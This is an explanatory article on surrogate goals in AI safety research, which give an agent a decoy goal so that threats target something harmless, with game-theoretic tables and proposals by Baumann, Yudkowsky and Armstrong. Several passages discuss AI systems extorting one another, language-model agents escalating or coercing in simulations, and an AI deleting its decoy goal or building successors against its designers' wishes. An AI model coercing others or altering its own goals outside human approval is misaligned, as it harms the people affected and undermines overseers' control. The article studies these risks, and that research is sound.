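# Surrogate goals: giving an agent an extra goal so that threats fall on something harmless

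## How threats work and why some are carried out

A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that goal instead of its real values. If the threatener carries out the threat, the damage falls on something harmless. The agent can be a person or an organisation, though most of the literature has AI systems in mind. The idea came out of research on suffering risks (risks of suffering on a very large scale) in 2016 and 2017.

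Baumann illustrates surrogate goals with two agents in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she hands over her money. Alice therefore changes her goals so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. If her dread is strong enough and Bob knows about it, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay to prevent this, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes a harmless sphere and Alice stays alive.

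Baumann concedes that a surrogate goal does not reduce the money Alice loses to extortion. It helps only when a threatener carries out a threat, so it is worth having only if that sometimes happens. It is a little strange that it would, because once Alice has refused to pay, killing her brings Bob no money and may send him to prison.

### Threats, trades and malice

In a threat, one party (the threatener) demands something of another (the target). The threatener says it will harm the target unless the target complies, even though doing so would also leave the threatener worse off.

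Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, which distinguishes it from harm that someone wants for its own sake. A sadist gains from the harm itself and doesn't need to make a demand. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, considers sadism and similar traits in powerful people a serious danger in their own right. A surrogate goal doesn't protect against them, because someone who wants Alice dead for its own sake would gain nothing from a platinum sphere instead.

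Trade is harder to distinguish from extortion, because a seller also withholds something until the buyer pays. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, distinguishes them using a default, roughly what each party would have done if it had just pursued its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make the target worse off than the default unless the target pays. Retaliation also hurts both parties, but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative that the other has done. Some cases are less clear. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion by this test if a pure egoist would by default have walked past.

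*Credible commitments* points out that an agent who makes a promise has to give something up when the promise works, whereas an agent who makes a threat has to do so when the threat fails. An agent therefore gives up very little by making a threat that the target believes.

### The two-step game

Game theorists assign numbers to outcomes to work out when a target should believe a threat. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number such that the agent's choices, including choices between gambles, amount to picking the option with the highest average. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses these numbers in a two-step game. The target first gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or does nothing.

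| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −R | +R |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −T | −C |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

T is larger than R, so the target would rather pay than suffer the harm. But if the target refuses, the threatener loses C by carrying out the threat and nothing by holding back, so it holds back whenever C is above zero. The target can foresee this, so it refuses. This is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of plans in which each party does the best it can at every point, including points that play never reaches.

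*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which two people own $10,000 each, and one of them has a button that would destroy all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000. If he knows that pressing the button would have no other effect on her, he should refuse, even though he stands to lose ten times what she asks, because she has no reason to press it.

That argument needs the target to know what execution would cost the threatener. Baumann drops the assumption. In the second version of the game the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat is θ, a number that only the threatener knows. It sets the price of the act against whatever the act brings in later, such as a reputation for ruthlessness. For some threateners θ is zero or more, and they go ahead. For others it is negative, and they were bluffing. The target knows only the chance P that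 it faces a threatener of the serious kind. Refusing costs P × T on average and giving in costs R, so the target should give in only if

R < P × T, or equivalently P > R/T.

If R = 30 and T = 100, the threshold is 0.3. When the chance of execution is 0.25, the target loses 25 on average by refusing and 30 by paying, so it rightly refuses. It then loses 100 one time in four, even though neither side has miscalculated. If the chance were 0.35, the target would pay and the threatener would have nothing to carry out. So in this game the harm comes from threats that are somewhat believable, but not believable enough to make the target pay. A threat that nobody could believe does no damage, and the target loses only money when a threat is fully convincing.

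A threatener that asks for 30 when a demand of 24 would have succeeded usually does not know how much the target stands to lose. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, trace many bargaining failures to this kind of uncertainty, because each party has to weigh a better deal against a higher risk of refusal. Suppose the chance of execution is again 0.25, and the threatener thinks the target's possible loss is 200 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Every target accepts a demand of 24. Only a target with 200 at stake accepts a demand of 49, but the threatener still does better by demanding 49, which brings in 29.4 on average. Four targets in ten then refuse, and the threatener carries out a quarter of the threats they refuse, or one in ten of all threats. Hammond and colleagues add that smarter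 agents may not fix this by default, since the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

### Making a threat believable

The economist Daniel Ellsberg examined the threatener's side of the problem in a Boston lecture in March 1959, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his model, the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept a refusal or punish it. Punishing hurts the threatener too, so threats are inherently implausible. Ellsberg names four ways around this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down. It can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener to do, which is close to what Baumann's θ captures. Finally, it can appear irrational or, as with Hitler, be irrational.

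All four work by raising P, but none is sure to raise it above R/T. If a threatener binds itself and still fails to convince the target, both are worse off.

Tim Harford's *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013) describes a robbery in December 1958 that shows how little it can take for a threat to work. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter with a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it unless the teller filled a bag with cash. A cool-headed teller might have reasoned that, if refused, the woman would do best to pick up the glass and try another bank, but this teller paid. Police caught the woman at a second robbery with a glass of tap water. The money belonged to the bank, so R was close to zero for the teller, and a very small doubt about the woman's sanity was enough to make the threat work.

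Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls a threshold of this kind a "critical risk". He uses the term for the probability of an American nuclear strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. For a target deciding whether to pay, the critical risk is R/T.

### Other ways threats come to be executed

In the same paper, Ellsberg lists reasons why deterrence might fail even when it should hold by American estimates: the estimates may be badly wrong, circumstances may shift, or the other side may act on impulse or through a subordinate without authority. Misjudgement can also make a threat fail in the threat game. A target who puts the chance of execution at 0.25 when it is really 0.6 refuses to pay 30 and so faces an average loss of 60.

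When two sides make conflicting commitments, a threat can be carried out even though both foresaw this and neither wanted it. A credible commitment is a course of action that a party has bound itself to, by making backing out impossible or harmful to itself, and that others believe it will follow. Commitments change a party's bargaining position, which is how good a deal it can expect given how each side would fare if talks broke down. A threatener has nothing to gain from threatening a target that clearly cannot give in, but a target has reason to give in if the threatener clearly cannot back down. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both do so before seeing what the other did, the target refuses and the threat is carried out.

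DiGiovanni describes a case with two AI systems in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research on ways of bargaining that leave no party worse off. Each system can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in 60%, so their demands cannot both be met. DiGiovanni doubts that it is enough for each system to commit only if the other has not already made a conflicting commitment, because an agent that will visibly back down when it meets a high demand invites high demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when two programs can simulate each other exactly. The threatener might make no threat because it foresees that the target will refuse, or the target might give in because it foresees that the threatener will commit to the threat.

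Commitment and misjudgement can also combine to cause a threat to be carried out. Hammond and colleagues cite Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were out of action. It was valuable as a deterrent because it was hard to stop, but this also meant that a false alarm could have triggered a launch with little chance for anyone to call it off.

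Reputation works differently because the threatener may want a target to refuse. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter burns down that target's shop and the other nineteen pay, so θ for that one threat is comfortably positive.

Targets have reputations too. If a target pays once, others learn that threats work, so giving in can hurt it much more than losing the sum demanded. This is the reasoning behind the public American policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists. The policy may well reduce the number of threats, but when a threat comes anyway, the target is more likely to refuse one that is real. If a target treats paying 30 as a loss of 60, its threshold for giving in rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and it now refuses threats that have an even chance of being real.

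### Suffering risks and powerful agents

Researchers call a suffering risk "agential" when an agent would cause the suffering on purpose, rather than as a by-product or by letting it arise in nature. Such risks can come from malevolent rulers or from threats. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that in an escalating war, one side might threaten a worst-case outcome to force the other to yield.

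The threshold shows why such threats could become extreme. A threatener who is not very believable can make up for it by threatening something worse. If there is a 1% chance that the threat will be carried out, a threatener demanding 30 has to threaten a loss of more than 3,000. The most effective threat is the harm the target finds most terrible, which may be the suffering of others if the target cares about them. Baumann applies this to an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what people want. Another AI system trying to extort it would look for the most effective violation of human preferences, such as killing people.

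Baumann was writing about future systems, but by 2025 Hammond and colleagues could point to AI agents that trade million-dollar assets and tools that recommend actions to commanders in battle. They list coercion and extortion among the ways such agents could come into conflict, and expect both to become easier to carry out and harder to detect as agents get better at hacking, unless defences keep pace. They also regard the ability to commit as dual-use, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a bargain can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Ransomware also works better when the victim trusts the attacker to restore the data after payment. The *Center on Long-Term Risk annual review and fundraiser 2025* describes conflict between powerful AI systems as the main subject of the group's research on suffering risks.

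The case for expecting extortion between AI systems still rests more on incentives than on observed cases. The closest evidence Hammond and colleagues offer comes from simulations. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, language models ran eight imaginary states, and all five models tested escalated conflicts in some form even when they had peaceful options. Campedelli and colleagues found in the same year that merely assigning roles to language-model agents could lead to coercion or manipulation. Both studies used old models in artificial settings, and neither shows an AI system carrying out a threat when doing so set back its own goals.

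Few people could make themselves dread a platinum sphere, and fewer could prove to Bob that they did. But the designers of an AI system could give it such a goal from the start, and a threatener able to run a faithful simulation of the system could check that it had the goal.

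## The first versions, and the objection that the agent would delete the decoy

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on game theory and decision theory, proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. His colleague Baumann heard the idea from him in conversation and published the first post about it in December 2017, which also named it. This history comes from the Center's list of research on the subject, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and from the acknowledgements in Baumann's post. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, awarded the post $2,000 in a contest open from 3 November to 31 December 2017. The Center republished the post in February 2018.

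Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for early work on the dangers of advanced AI, considered a similar device in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He last edited the article on 5 December 2017, so it existed by the month Baumann's post came out. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the two as independent. In an older version of its list, the Center credited Yudkowsky with having "proposed" the idea, but it now says he "considered" it. The newer word is more accurate because he brings up the device mainly to explain why it would fail.

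### A piece of paper as the worst possible event

Yudkowsky was concerned with "hyperexistential" risks, the risks of outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose designers gave a very capable AI a function V that ranks outcomes exactly as humans would. A small error could make the AI pursue −V instead, and so aim for the worst world by human standards. The AI could also identify the worst outcome, and anyone trying to extort it could threaten to bring that outcome about.

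An obvious patch is to give the AI the utility function U = V + W, where the worst possible outcome under W is for a certain string to appear on a piece of paper. Yudkowsky's string is the SHA-256 hash of "Nopenopenope", plus 17. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, and this number is so long that nobody would write it by accident. An extorter would then threaten to write the string. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with paper bearing the string, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

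Sign errors do happen. When OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings, a bug reversed the reward. Raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write only that kind of text.

A decoy must be much stronger to guard against a flipped sign than to deflect threats. A threatener needs only a slight reason to prefer the paper to the real harm, but an AI with a flipped sign puts all its resources wherever they lower U the most. W therefore has to make the paper worse than any real harm the AI could do with the same resources. Each additional sheet also has to make matters worse, or the AI would write one sheet and use the rest of its resources for real harm. Even then, W helps only if the error flips all of U. If it flips only V, the AI avoids the paper and pursues the worst world anyway.

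A decoy this strong makes extortion easier. With a demand of 30, counting the paper as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 lowers the threshold for giving in from 0.3 to 0.03, so the AI pays in many cases where it would have refused before. Writing on a piece of paper also takes the threatener almost no effort. Baumann wanted Alice to respond to threats just as she did before changing her goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the surrogate and the original goal equal weight.

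### Why the AI would delete W

Agents usually have good reason to keep their goals, because a successor with different goals would pursue those instead. Yudkowsky argues that W is a rare exception, since people would produce the paper only because the AI disvalues it.

The AI judges possible successors by U, which includes its strong aversion to the paper. Extorters would write the string only because the AI is averse to it, and an AI with a flipped sign would write it only because W is part of its goals. If the successor lacks W, neither has a reason to write it. The AI can therefore best prevent the string from being written by building a successor that cares only about V. That successor is exactly as exposed to extortion and sign errors as the AI was before the patch.

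To illustrate how far the designers and the AI disagree, suppose the worst real harm counts as a loss of 100 under V and the paper as a loss of 1,000 under W. Suppose also that threateners carry out one threat in ten, whatever they threaten.

| Successor's goals | What threateners target | Average loss by V alone | Average loss by V + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| V + W | The paper | 0 | 100 |
| V | The real harm | 10 | 10 |
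| V + W + a new decoy worse than the paper | The new decoy | 0 | 0 |

The designers want W to stay because they care only about V, but the AI cares about V + W, so it would rather have threateners target the real harm.

This incentive depends on how much worse the AI considers the paper than the real harm. If both counted as 100, the AI would lose 10 whether it kept W or deleted it, so it would have no reason to prefer either. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of building a successor like itself, and reflectively stable if it would build only successors like itself. An AI that considers the paper far worse than any real harm is neither. An AI that considered them equally bad would be consistent but not stable if deleting W were the only alternative, because it would accept a successor with or without W.

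Baumann points out a further problem, shown in the bottom row of the table. The AI can do better than deleting W by giving its successor another decoy, so that threateners leave the paper alone. The successor then cares about the new decoy and has the same reason to add another. Equal weights do not prevent this, because the AI would still expect a loss of 0 if it adds a decoy and 10 if it changes nothing.

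The regress looks less dangerous than deletion. Each decoy is as harmless as the last, so V stays safe as long as threats keep moving to the newest one. But threateners have to know which decoy is the newest, and a threatener who loses track can go back to threatening real harm.

### An event that would happen anyway

Yudkowsky suggests fixing this by having W pick out an event that humans don't care about but that would happen at least once in the history of the universe if nobody prevented it. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without it would let the event happen. With the numbers above, a single occurrence lowers the AI's utility by 1,000, whereas deleting W avoids a loss of only 90. The designers would also have to set the weight of W so that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent the event and doesn't neglect V.

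A commenter on Baumann's post favours the same repair, and adds that preventing the event almost completely should take few resources. Baumann instead wants a surrogate so rare that it never affects Alice's ordinary decisions, but this is also what makes deleting it attractive.

The weight the AI gives the event is hard to set. If the event remains the worst thing possible, even a one-in-a-million chance of it could justify an enormous effort to prevent it. If the designers lower the weight until the AI makes little effort to prevent the event, the AI will consider some real harms worse, and extorters can threaten those again. The repair needs an event that the AI considers terrible and that is common in nature, yet easy to rule out almost entirely. Yudkowsky does not give an example of such an event.

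### Leaving out fates worse than death

Yudkowsky prefers a different solution for early systems. He would build an AI that performs limited tasks and avoids affecting the world in ways its operators hadn't approved. He would never give it a full representation of human values, least of all the parts that identify what people consider worse than death. If an error then flipped the sign of its goals, the AI would lack the information to work out which outcomes are worse than death.

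He doesn't think designers can keep an AI this far from ordinary catastrophes, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Fates worse than death are easier to stay away from, because most simple goals, if pursued without limit, would lead an AI to kill everyone, and only a few would lead it to keep people alive and suffering.

An early AI should therefore not try to learn human values in general, because a complete account of what people value also identifies what they would hate most. Yudkowsky allows a possible exception for an AI that learns from examples labelled by people, if they give death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

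Two readers of the article objected in comments on Arbital, the website that published it. One pointed out that such an AI would not care whether humanity went extinct or suffered something worse, and would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die. The other doubted that anyone could learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue, because valuing the absence of pain means comparing it with pain. The single label partly answers the second reader, since an AI could learn that pain is bad without learning that some pain is worse than death. It doesn't answer the first, because the AI is meant not to distinguish between death and something worse.

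This plan also protects less well against extortion than a working surrogate goal would. A threatener gains nothing by threatening torture instead of death, but it can still threaten death, and people die if it carries out the threat.

### Forbidding further changes

Baumann does not think Yudkowsky's objection is insurmountable. Alice could commit to never changing her goals again, for instance by also wanting her new goals to stay the same. If the commitment held, it would prevent both the deletion of the surrogate goal and the regress.

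He admits it isn't clear how to make such a commitment. Simply making it impossible for Alice to change her goals could do harm, because there may be good reasons to change them that nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni describes a case where a ban would rule out surrogate goals themselves. Developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. A war between AI systems then kills everyone, and the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exemption for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. The exemption would need careful wording, since an AI allowed to add one surrogate goal could use the same permission to add another.

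In the comments on Baumann's post, someone suggested a narrower rule that protects only Alice's dread of the sphere. A critic replied that an agent might get around this rule by changing how it makes decisions so as to resist extortion, which could amount to changing its goals. It might even destroy itself if it thought the danger of spheres outweighed its usual reasons to survive. Another commenter answered that the surrogate could be about as hard for a threatener to bring about as the things the agent really fears most. The agent would then destroy itself only when its original goals would also justify it.

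Another reply in the thread is that threateners might punish Alice for deleting her surrogate, because deleting it would strengthen her bargaining position and weaken theirs. This may well be true of Yudkowsky's version, in which they would lose a powerful threat that is easy to carry out. It is less convincing when the surrogate matches the original goal, since they could return to their old threats with little loss.

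Baumann also mentions a dormant version, in which Alice starts to dread the sphere only when someone threatens her. Until then she has only her original goals and, he thinks, no incentive to remove the trigger. But once someone threatens her, she has the same reasons to change her goals as in the version where she always dreads the sphere.

### Choosing a policy instead of a goal

Baumann's other reply is that some agents would not need to change their goals. Under updateless decision theory, an agent picks the best policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do in every situation it might face, and follows it rather than choosing the best action at each moment. If the best policy for an agent that cares only about V is to take threats about the paper seriously, it will do so without caring about the paper itself.

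Suppose a target faces two equally common kinds of threatener. Both demand 30 and threaten a real harm of 100. One kind carries out a refused threat with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.35, and the target knows which kind it is facing. It refuses the first kind, losing 25 on average, and pays the second kind 30, so its average loss across both kinds is 27.5. Now suppose it responds in the same way to threats about the paper, and threateners slightly prefer to threaten the paper. It still pays half the time, but the threats it refuses no longer harm it, so its average loss falls to 15.

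An agent that decided afresh each time could not get this benefit. Once someone had threatened to write on the paper, the agent would see that the writing was harmless and refuse to pay. Threateners would foresee this and threaten the real harm instead, bringing the agent's average loss back to 27.5. An updateless agent pays because it compares whole policies, and the policy with the lower average loss includes paying.

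Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to this agent, because its utility function contains no W to delete. The regress does not start either, since the agent has no wish to protect the paper. But the policy helps only against threats. The agent's utility function is still V, so an error that flipped the sign would still give −V. Baumann's claim is also conditional, because an updateless agent might do better by refusing every threat, if this stopped threateners from making them.

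Updateless decision theory does not obviously remove the need for a commitment either. DiGiovanni counts deciding to follow the theory from now on as a commitment, and threateners would still have to believe that the agent would stick to its policy. An ordinary agent that could bind itself to the same policy would also not need to change its goals.

### Two alternatives from Stuart Armstrong

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested two other ways of changing a utility function. Baumann quotes the first as an answer to Robert Miles, who had asked whether any utility function leads to good outcomes when maximised and avoids bad ones when minimised. Armstrong gives one excellent outcome a score of 1, another excellent outcome a score of −1, and everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about which gambles between outcomes are possible, an agent with a flipped sign aims for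 the second excellent outcome, which is also the worst thing anyone could threaten the original agent with.

The drawback is that every other outcome scores 0, so the agent distinguishes between a mild disappointment and a catastrophe only by how they affect its chances of reaching the two excellent outcomes. Armstrong's more practical version starts from an ordinary utility function with scores between 0 and 1, and multiplies the score by a switch that the agent can easily set to 1 or −1. The agent then aims for the same best world whether it maximises or minimises the product, and only the position of the switch differs.

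Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the switch. The agent scores the best world at −1 if the switch is in the wrong position, and a ruined world at 0. It would therefore prefer a successor that ignores the switch, even though extorters would then threaten that successor with a ruined world.

Armstrong's other proposal, in *Change utility, reduce extortion*, uses no decoy. The designers choose a level of utility so low that the world would realistically fall below it only if some AI were deliberately making things worse. Even human extinction is above this level. They then change the utility function so that any outcome below the level counts as no worse than the level. Extorters gain nothing by threatening outcomes below that level, and the change should rarely affect the AI's other decisions.

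If the AI treats no loss as greater than 1,000, for example, its expected loss from a threat with a 1% chance of execution is at most 10, so it refuses a demand for 30. It also has no reason to remove the cut-off, because a successor without one would give up resources to avoid outcomes that the AI considers no worse than the cut-off. In this respect the cut-off is more stable than Yudkowsky's W. However, an executed threat still does real harm, and the cut-off only limits how extreme a harm is worth threatening.

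Armstrong also describes a variant in which the cut-off gets the lowest score. The AI scores all outcomes worse than the cut-off slightly higher than the cut-off, but still ranks them in the right order. An extorter would then aim for exactly the cut-off, and an AI that somehow ended up below it would still try to avoid the worst outcomes.

Commenters found ways around a lower limit. If the AI's utility has no upper limit, an extorter can threaten to cap it, and losing unlimited gains could be as bad as suffering unlimited losses. An upper limit would prevent this, but Armstrong's proposal is for an AI whose possible gains are unlimited, and an upper limit would almost certainly give some of them up. An extorter could also wait until the AI had made the world extremely good and then threaten to take it all away. An AI that expected this might stop improving the world before the extorter would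 strike.

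## Baumann's design of 2017

In Baumann's design, Alice keeps her original utility function U and adds a term V for her aversion to the platinum sphere, which is exactly 42.82 cm across. From then on, she pursues U + V.

Suppose Bob demands 30 and Alice counts her death as a loss of 100. She gives V enough weight that the sphere also counts as a loss of 100.

| Outcome | By Alice's original goals | By her new goals |
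|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | −30 | −30 |
| Alice refuses, Bob kills her | −100 | −100 |
| Alice refuses, Bob makes the sphere | 0 | −100 |
| Alice refuses, Bob does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only when Bob makes the sphere. Alice decides by her new goals, so she pays to prevent the sphere exactly when she would have paid to save her life, and Bob collects as often as before. These payments may make him more powerful, so Baumann would combine the surrogate goal with other measures against extortion.

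Alice could replace her old goal instead of adding to it, and *Research priorities for preventing threats*, a list of open questions, allows for a full or partial replacement. Bob would then gain nothing by threatening to kill her. But if she no longer minded dying, she would also stop checking for traffic before she crossed the road. A reply in the comments on Baumann's post favours adding a goal, because Alice would still react sensibly if someone threatened her life by mistake.

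People may already have something like surrogate goals. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books could be an example, since burning a flag does no direct damage to the country it stands for. He calls this interpretation debatable, and presumably nobody planned for these reactions to work this way.

### Leaving ordinary decisions alone

Baumann asks for non-interference, meaning that the surrogate goal should not change what Alice does when nobody is threatening her. A badly chosen surrogate could easily fail this test. Oesterheld and colleagues, who use the example of an AI agent with the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money, worry that it might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which artists burn banknotes.

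The sphere avoids this problem because it is rare. Platinum spheres of that size don't normally occur in nature, and Alice could make her surrogate rarer still by specifying a temperature or a complicated, irregular shape. But rarity only protects her against chance encounters. She knows somebody might make the sphere to extort her, so she has a reason to buy up platinum or pay people to watch the foundries, which is a waste of money by her original goals.

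The dormant version avoids the waste because only a threat activates it. Alice doesn't mind if a sculptor makes a sphere for an exhibition, so the surrogate no longer has to be rare. In its research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a non-profit, describes a similar option in which the target commits to acting as if it had the surrogate goal whenever it faces a threat.

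A dormant goal needs a trigger that can recognise threats, and Baumann expects these to be hard to distinguish from trade. Suppose Bob tells Alice that he has ordered a sphere for his garden and will cancel the order for 30. If he wants the sphere, he is offering a trade, because he would have bought it even if Alice had no money. If he ordered it only so he could offer to cancel it, he is extorting her. He says the same words in both cases, so the trigger has to respond to his motives.

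Both kinds of mistake harm Alice. If the trigger fails to detect a threat, she calmly refuses, and Bob learns to threaten her life next time. If it mistakes a trade for a threat, she spends resources to prevent something harmless, and other people learn to exploit her by ordering spheres.

Detection should be easier if the surrogate is something that hardly anyone would do for its own sake. In one scenario by Oesterheld and colleagues, a fraudulent company phones a restaurant owner and says it will burn its own money unless he buys a listing in its directory. It has no obvious reason to do this except to pressure him. One of their methods decides in a separate step whether a situation contains a surrogate threat, before the surrogate has any effect. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. Some are deliberately confusing, such as a bush fire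 "threatening" a house with money inside.

A surrogate that never affects Alice's ordinary behaviour is also harder for Bob to believe in, a problem that Baumann returned to in 2018.

### Keeping the surrogate apart from the original goal

Suppose Alice had chosen the prevention of murder as her surrogate goal. Bob could then damage both goals by killing her. If each goal counts for 100, her death would be a loss of 200, and she would pay once the chance of Bob carrying out his threat reached 15%, instead of 30%. She would be easier to extort, and Bob would still kill her if he carried out the threat. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate to be "orthogonal" to the original goals, so that no single act harms both.

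Bob can still threaten two separate acts at once. Suppose he carries out one refused threat in five. If he threatens only to make the sphere, Alice loses 20 on average by refusing, as measured by her new goals, so she won't pay 30. If he threatens to make the sphere and kill her, she loses 40 on average by refusing, so she pays. Caring somewhat more about the sphere than about her life wouldn't solve this. If the sphere counted as a loss of 120, she would lose 24 on average by refusing the sphere threat and would still turn Bob down, so he would still have a reason to threaten her life as well.

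Baumann suggests that the sphere's badness should grow with its size, without limit. If Alice's dread is proportional to the volume, a sphere 54 cm across counts as 200. Bob can then make his threat worse by choosing a larger sphere, as long as the extra platinum costs him less than killing her would.

But a surrogate without a limit can also give Bob new threats. Alice can die only once, so if she cares only about her own life and money, he could never threaten a loss much greater than 100. By threatening her with a large enough sphere, he can make her pay even if there is only a 1% chance that he will carry out the threat. The surrogate should therefore become worse at about the same rate as the original harm, and stop where the original harm stops. This matters less for an AI system that cares about millions of people, because threateners can already threaten it with enormous losses.

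### Keeping threats as attractive as before

Baumann calls a change of goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats against the agent more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He argues that a surrogate should be as close to neutral as possible.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives three ratios that can serve as a rough test of neutrality:

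- what the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what it costs the threatener to carry out the threat
- what the target loses by paying, divided by how much more it loses if it refuses and the threatener goes ahead
- the harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener.

By this rule of thumb, extortion works well only if the ratios of gain to cost and harm to cost are above 1 and the ratio for paying is below 1. The table applies the rule to the woman who demands $1,000 and can press a button to destroy another person's $10,000. In the last three rows, the target has a surrogate that he dreads as much as losing the $10,000.

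| What the threatener would do | Gain ÷ cost | Loss from paying ÷ extra loss from refusing | Harm ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the $10,000, at a cost of $500 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Violate the surrogate, at a cost of $490 | 2.04 | 0.11 | 20.4 |
| Violate the surrogate, at a cost of $50 | 20 | 0.11 | 200 |
| Violate the surrogate, at a cost of $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |

At $490 the surrogate is almost neutral, and the $10 saving gives her a reason to prefer it. The Effective Altruism Foundation asks for a small discount like this so that the surrogate encourages at most slightly more threats. At $50 she would also choose the surrogate, but extortion would become far more profitable. At $5,000 she would ignore the surrogate and threaten the real money.

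An unattractive surrogate does not by itself make a change hostile. If Alice reacts to death threats as she always did, Bob has all his old options and one new one, which can't leave him worse off. A change is hostile if it makes the old threats less effective. For example, Baumann says Alice could commit firmly to never giving in, or come to value punishing extortionists for its own sake.

Threateners lose by such changes, so they have a reason to punish anyone who makes them. Bob might announce that he will burn down the house of any person who commits to never paying. Alice doesn't yet dread spheres when she is deciding whether to change her goals, so he would threaten her house or her life instead, and the punishment would do real damage. Bob would also lose something by carrying it out and get no money from Alice, so it makes most sense for a threatener who wants to frighten other targets.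 Baumann does not consider this argument decisive, and thinks hostile measures might be worthwhile anyway.

Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate first, so that any punishment for later hostile measures falls on the surrogate. DiGiovanni also thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if they come before all other bargaining commitments. But the order may not protect Alice if Bob can foresee the whole plan. If he expects her to adopt a surrogate and then refuse to pay anyone, he has a reason to punish her for the adoption itself, while she still cares only about her money and her life.

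Friendly changes avoid punishment but help extortionists. Baumann points out that death threats are illegal, so Bob might find it safer to threaten to make a sphere. Suppose this raises the chance that he carries out a refused threat from 0.25 to 0.35. Alice would have refused a death threat, losing 25 on average, but she pays 30 to prevent the sphere. By her original goals, she has lost more than she would have without a surrogate, whereas a neutral surrogate would have reduced her loss to zero. The surrogate may also tempt people who would never have dared to make a death threat.

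Small concessions can also add up if an agent keeps adding surrogates to protect earlier ones. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that each new surrogate has to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last. If each takes the threatener 2% fewer resources, the amount needed halves after 35 rounds, and the target may give away far more than with a single surrogate.

### Surrogates that change with the circumstances

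A solid platinum sphere 42.82 cm across would weigh almost 900 kilograms and contain tens of millions of dollars' worth of metal. Bob could sell the metal afterwards, but most extortionists could never afford to buy it, and they would go on threatening to kill Alice. A platinum refinery could make the sphere easily, so the same surrogate can be useless against one threatener and very easy for another to target.

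The surrogate's attractiveness as a target also changes over time. Baumann notes that better mining technology could make platinum spheres easy to produce, or other industries could use up all the platinum and make them hard to produce. Neither change would make killing Alice correspondingly easier or harder. He therefore recommends a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does, while remaining separate from it.

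If no single object has this property, Alice could adopt what Baumann calls a "surrogate goal function", a rule that assigns a surrogate to every set of circumstances so that threats are as attractive as they would have been without a surrogate. For example, if killing Alice would cost a threatener $5,000, the rule might select an object that would cost that threatener slightly less than $5,000 to make. If she hired bodyguards and the cost of killing her rose to $50,000, the rule would select a more expensive object.

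Oesterheld and colleagues use a simple rule of this kind. If a business rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user, the corresponding surrogate threat is to burn $100. The price of platinum no longer matters, and the rule works for both rich and poor threateners.

Even this rule matches only what the threatener spends. A company that spreads false rumours about a restaurant may face a lawsuit, whereas one that burns its own cash probably won't. The rumours might also bring the company some of the restaurant's customers, while burning cash brings it nothing. A better rule would have to include estimates of what the lawsuit would cost and what the customers would be worth, and the threatener often knows more about both than the target does.

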